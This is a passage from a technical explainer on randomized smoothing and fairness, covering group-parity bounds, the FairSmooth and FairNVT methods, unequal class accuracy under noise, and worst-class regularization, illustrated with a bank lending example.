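Noise reduced the gap by 3 to 4 points without lowering accuracy. But part of this reduction only reversed the increase from adding the sensitive part. On the big-nose task, the simple parity penalty gave a slightly smaller gap than the full method. Noise also lowered balanced accuracy on that task from 74.7% to 71.5%, so the model became worse at predicting one of the two classes.

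Tang and colleagues measured how much group information remained by training attackers to predict gender from the smiling model's finished representations. An attacker was right 99.0% of the time with the clean sensitive part, 51.7% with the noisy one and 52.1% with the full representation. The last figure understates how much gender information the full representation contains, because it includes the task part unchanged, and an attacker that used only that part was right 68.3% of the time. A better attacker could ignore the noisy part and do at least as well. Making the attacker larger did not achieve this, since even one with ten hidden layers reached only 52.4%.

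FairNVT has no certificate because of its task part. The length limit caps how much two people's sensitive parts can differ before noise is added, so the total variation distance for the noisy part alone is at most 0.16 at the middle of the three noise levels that Tang and colleagues tried. The task part receives no noise, so its total variation distance has no such limit.

The protection also depends on how many noisy copies a consumer can get. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 copies of the sensitive part, the attacker's accuracy rose from 52.1% to 92.5%. In the earlier example, where noise of 4 left a distance of 0.10 between the two groups, averaging 50 copies would reduce the noise to 0.57 and raise the distance to 0.62. A smoothed classifier needs many noisy copies to give a stable answer, but a producer who uses noise to hide group membership should release only one noisy copy per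 person.

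## How smoothing affects gaps between groups

Smoothing a bank's lending model limits how differently the model can treat two similar applicants. This limits the gap between Blue and Green approval rates too, but the limit is useful only if the two groups have similar records. Smoothing can also reduce accuracy much more for some kinds of input than for others.

### From similar pairs to similar groups

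With the noise that Yeom and Fredrikson prescribe, a smoothed model is individually fair, so its demographic parity gap is at most the earthmover distance between the groups. Dwork and colleagues point to a simple proof of this limit, which works by pairing people:

1. Pair each Blue applicant with a Green one. If the groups differ in size, split people into fractions.
2. Within each pair, the approval probabilities differ by at most the distance between the two people.
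3. The Blue approval rate minus the Green one is the average of these differences, so it is at most the average distance within pairs.
4. This is true of every possible pairing, so the pairing with the smallest average distance gives the lowest limit. That smallest average is the earthmover distance.

Write a(x) for the smoothed model's probability of approving person x. For a random pair with Blue member X and Green member Y, where E is an average,

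demographic parity gap = |E[a(X) − a(Y)]| ≤ E[d(X, Y)]

If no two people are more than 1 apart, the limit can't be lower, because some individually fair rule has a gap exactly equal to it. The bank can calculate the limit without repayment labels. Pairing only the people who would repay gives a similar limit on the equal opportunity gap, but the bank then has to know who they are.

#### Two groups with similar incomes

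Suppose a smoothed model uses only income as input, and the noise has a standard deviation of $8,000. The Gaussian theorem implies that approval probabilities differ by at most 0.5 for every $10,000 difference in income. If the bank can pair every Blue applicant with a Green applicant who earns $1,000 less, the parity gap is at most 0.05 for any original model.

This limit, like individual fairness, holds for a lottery but not for a majority vote. If all Blue applicants earn $40,500, all Green applicants earn $39,500, and the original model approves incomes above $40,000, a majority vote approves every Blue applicant and no Green applicants.

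#### Two groups in different postcodes

With a weight of 1 on postcode, north and south are one unit apart. The best pairing matches 20 northerners from each group and 20 southerners from each group, which leaves 60 of the 100 pairs one unit apart. The limit on the gap is therefore about 0.60, the same as the gap before smoothing. In the earlier example, the smoothed model approved 74% of Blue applicants and 26% of Green ones, a gap of 0.48.

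Reducing the limit to 0.05 requires noise on postcode almost five times as large as the distance between north and south. The model then approves northerners with probability 54% and southerners with probability 46%. Adding this much noise to income would hide most of its relationship to repayment.

Smoothing can even create a gap. Suppose all Blue applicants earn $50,000, all Green applicants earn $30,000, and the original model approves only applicants who earn more than $55,000. It refuses everyone, so the gap is zero. With noise of $8,000, the approval probability becomes 27% for Blue applicants and 0.1% for Green ones.

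### Imposing parity on distant groups

For groups that are far apart, Dwork and colleagues proposed requiring parity between the groups and keeping individual fairness only within each one. Their method treats each member of one group like a mixture of people from the other. It chooses the mixtures so that together they match the other group's overall makeup, while keeping people as close as possible to those in their mixtures.

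At the bank, 60% of Blue applicants and 20% of Green applicants have a steady income. The distance between steady and irregular earners is 0.5. The method treats steady Green earners like steady Blue earners. It treats each irregular Green earner like a steady Blue earner half the time and like an irregular Blue earner the other half.

| | Steady income | Irregular income | Overall approval rate |
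|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0.80 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Green | 0.80 | 0.55 | 60% |

Within each group, differences are at most 0.5, as the metric requires. But an irregular earner's chance is 0.25 higher if they are Green than if they are Blue. Averaged over all Green applicants, this violation is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20, which is the earthmover distance and the most that the method allows.

Dwork and colleagues also suggest changing the metric so that the strongest members of the two groups count as similar, because unequal access to resources may have kept some people from developing their potential. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) considers a separate randomized classifier for each group. Exact parity can leave the optimization with no solution, and the paper uses an adjustable parameter to control how strict parity has to be.

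### Adding noise to the model's parameters

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Input-agnostic Certified Group Fairness via Gaussian Parameter Smoothing*, aimed smoothing at group fairness directly. Their method, FairSmooth, adds noise to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and leaves the applicant's record unchanged:

1. Train a separate network for each group, using only that group's data. A penalty keeps the networks' parameters close together.
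2. Average the groups' parameters to get one overall network.
3. For each applicant, run the overall network many times with Gaussian noise added to its parameters, and average the answers.

The certificate compares the overall network with the network for the applicant's own group, after smoothing both. For K groups, their outputs differ by at most

(K − 1) · d / (K · σ · √(2π))

where σ is the noise and d is the largest distance between any two groups' parameters. With two groups, d = 0.5 and σ = 1, the limit is 0.10. The proof resembles the one for noisy records, but here the two bell curves surround two sets of parameters. The applicant's record plays no part in it, so the limit holds for every possible record, even if future applicants come from a different population.

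The certificate implies that the overall model's parity gap exceeds the gap between the groups' own models by at most twice the certified amount. It does not limit the parity gap itself. If both groups' networks had learned to approve applicants from the north and refuse those from the south, their parameters could be identical and the certificate would be 0, while the gap would still be 0.60. The definition of fairness also assumes that each group's own network is the best one for that group. A network trained on few Green applicants, or on biased labels, is a poor standard, and it may become a worse one as the population changes.

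#### Results for FairSmooth

Jin, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Adult and COMPAS, and also ran it without the penalty or without the noise.

| Version | Adult, sex: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap | COMPAS, race: accuracy | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 84% | 0.20 | 0.22 | 59% | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Penalty only | 81% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.07 | 0.10 |
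| Both | 84% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 66% | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Noise alone left a parity gap on Adult about as large as the ordinary network's in Zhao and Gordon's experiment (0.19). The full method did much better, and it matched or beat nine other methods on most measures. On Adult with sex as the attribute, the full method and Gupta and colleagues' method both had a parity gap of 0.05, but Gupta and colleagues' method had 81% accuracy and an equalized odds gap of 0.22.

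The comparison may make FairSmooth look better than it is. One competing method was right only 31% of the time on COMPAS, so reversing all its yes-or-no answers would have made it right 69% of the time, more often than FairSmooth. Jin, Zhang and colleagues ran six of the competing methods with default settings, which may not have suited these datasets.

The reported certificates are 0.0147 for Adult and 0.0114 for COMPAS. The measured parity gaps are larger, which is possible because the certificates don't bound the parity gap. The certificates also don't match the described settings. For Adult, the reported parameter distance is 0.0074, so the formula gives 0.0147 only if the noise level is about 0.1, but the smallest level listed is 0.25.

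The researchers tested the claim about different populations on random subsets containing between 5% and 40% of the test data. FairSmooth's results stayed fairly stable. But random subsets differ only by chance, so this test doesn't show how FairSmooth would perform after a recession or in another city.

### Unequal losses of accuracy

Noise added to the input can affect some classes far more than others. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. They trained each classifier with the same amount of noise they later used for smoothing. With noise of 0.12, one classifier recognized 67% of cats and 92% of cars. With noise of 1, the rates were 22% for cats and 68% for ships, the best class at that level. These figures are averages over repeated runs.

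| Noise (σ) | Least accurate class | Most accurate class | Average certified radius of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 |
| 2 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 |

Above a noise level of 1, the gap between the best and worst classes narrows only because the best class gets worse too, which is a form of levelling down. A developer who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that more noise is better.

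Some of the imbalance exists before smoothing. In a separate test by Mohapatra and colleagues, the accuracy of pretrained CIFAR-10 classifiers ranged from 78% to 96% across classes without added noise. Smoothing those classifiers with noise of 0.5 reduced accuracy to zero for more than three-quarters of the classes, while accuracy for one class was 98%.

#### Why some regions shrink

Smoothing affects gaps between groups because of the shape of the region in which a model gives a particular answer. Cohen and colleagues showed that a majority vote does not move a straight boundary. A small region surrounded by other answers shrinks, because noise can move a record out of it in every direction.

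Suppose a bank's model uses one number to decide whether to approve each applicant. It approves anyone whose number is between −1 and 1 or above 10. The Green applicants who would repay are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the Blue applicants who would repay are all above 10. Before smoothing, the model approves every Green and Blue applicant who would repay.

For an input at exactly 1, noise moves half of the copies above the approval region and a few more below −1. Fewer than half of the copies are approved, so the smoothed model rejects the input and the boundary moves inwards.

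| Noise (σ) | Region still approved | Green repayers approved | Blue repayers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 to 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | −0.93 to 0.93 | 93% | 100% |
| 1.25 | −0.74 to 0.74 | 74% | 100% |
| 1.4 | −0.48 to 0.48 | 48% | 100% |
| 1.5 | none | 0% | 100% |

The equal opportunity gap grows from 0 to 1, although the noise doesn't depend on anyone's group. The approval rate for Green repayers drops suddenly because of the majority vote. At a noise level of 1.5, a lottery that used the approval probabilities would still approve about 47% of them.

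With more features, a region disappears at much lower noise. Mohapatra and colleagues calculated that, with two possible answers, a ball-shaped region of radius 1 disappears at noise of 1.48 for one feature, 0.65 for three and 0.14 for 50.

Training with noise partly compensates for smoothing's effect on compact regions, because it tends to enlarge them. At high noise, it can enlarge some of them so much that they displace the regions of other classes. Training with ten noisy copies of each image instead of one raised accuracy on the worst class from 67% to 76% at a noise level of 0.12, but with 50 copies and a noise level of 0.5, accuracy on the worst class fell to 0%.

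Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found a similar pattern in adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered to fool it. The error rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats, but only from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. They report similar observations for randomized smoothing. Their explanation differs, because in their mathematical example error rises more for the more spread-out class. A class may therefore be at risk either because its region is small or because it was already hard to recognize.

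### Evidence on demographic groups

These experiments show that smoothing can distribute errors very unevenly across object classes such as cats and cars, but they don't measure whether it does so across groups defined by sex or race.

In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) used photographs of faces to measure the share of each group that a model classifies correctly and that lies more than a given distance from the nearest decision boundary. Two groups can have equal accuracy but very different results on this measure. In one of the paper's diagrams, a model classifies everyone correctly, but a small change to the input can flip its answer for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of another.

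The exact distance is hard to calculate for a neural network, so they estimated it in two ways. A successful attack gives an upper limit, and a certified radius from randomized smoothing gives a lower limit. In almost all cases they found subgroups that were less robust, some of them defined by race or gender. In one example, a change of size 0.5 altered the predicted age group of a Black woman but not that of a white man. They consider predicting age from faces a flawed task and used it only as an illustration. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) compared the two kinds of estimate on 151 subsets of five datasets and concluded that smoothing can give a meaningful measure of this bias.

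Noise could change more predictions for a group close to the decision boundary, so smoothing might well reduce that group's accuracy more. But it won't necessarily do so, because noise can also correct wrong predictions. The results for FairSmooth and FairNVT concern noise in the parameters and in the representation, so they don't show how input noise would affect a lending model.

### Protecting the worst class

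*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method intended to make smoothed classifiers perform more evenly across classes. The method starts from a confusion matrix, a table that gives the share of each class that the model mislabels as each other class. Adding up these shares for a class gives its error rate.

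They proved that the worst class's error rate on new data is at most the sum of two terms. The first is a multiple of the matrix's largest singular value, which they call the principal eigenvalue and which summarizes how large and how concentrated the mistakes are. The second depends on the network and shrinks as the smallest class gets more training examples. They state this second term only up to an unspecified constant, so the theorem gives a reason for the training method but not a usable certificate.

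Training then penalizes the mistakes that contribute most to the singular value. Suppose there are only two classes, and a model mislabels 40% of cats as cars and 10% of cars as cats. The singular value is 0.4, the error rate for cats. Only the mistakes about cats contribute to it, so only those mistakes receive the extra penalty. As training continues, the method recalculates the table and adjusts the penalties.

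Jin, Huang and colleagues used this penalty to retrain existing CIFAR-10 classifiers for ten passes through the data. Each cell below gives certified accuracy over all classes, then for the worst class. The middle column shows results for a competing fairness method by Zhang and colleagues.

| Noise and radius | Original | Competing method | Singular value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12, radius 0.12 | 71.4% / 38% | 71.4% / 44% | 71.8% / 46% |
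| 0.25, radius 0.25 | 60.0% / 32% | 60.2% / 36% | 60.0% / 42% |
| 0.5, radius 0.5 | 41.4% / 14% | 40.2% / 16% | 41.2% / 20% |
| 0.5, radius 1 | 23.4% / 2% | 22.2% / 2% | 23.6% / 4% |

Accuracy on the worst class rose from 38% to 46% with almost no loss in overall accuracy, but remained far below the average. The test used only 50 images per class, so the rise amounts to four images. The improvement appeared at all three noise levels, which makes it more believable, though the tests are not independent if they used the same images.

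On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy on the class that had been worst before retraining rose from 26% to 32%, measured without requiring any radius. Another class may have become the worst after retraining.

The method also protects classes of answers rather than groups of people. A lender's confusion matrix would have two classes, people who repay and people who default, and would count Blue and Green applicants together. In the example where smoothing refused every Green repayer, the matrix would show an increase in refused repayers but not that all of them were Green.
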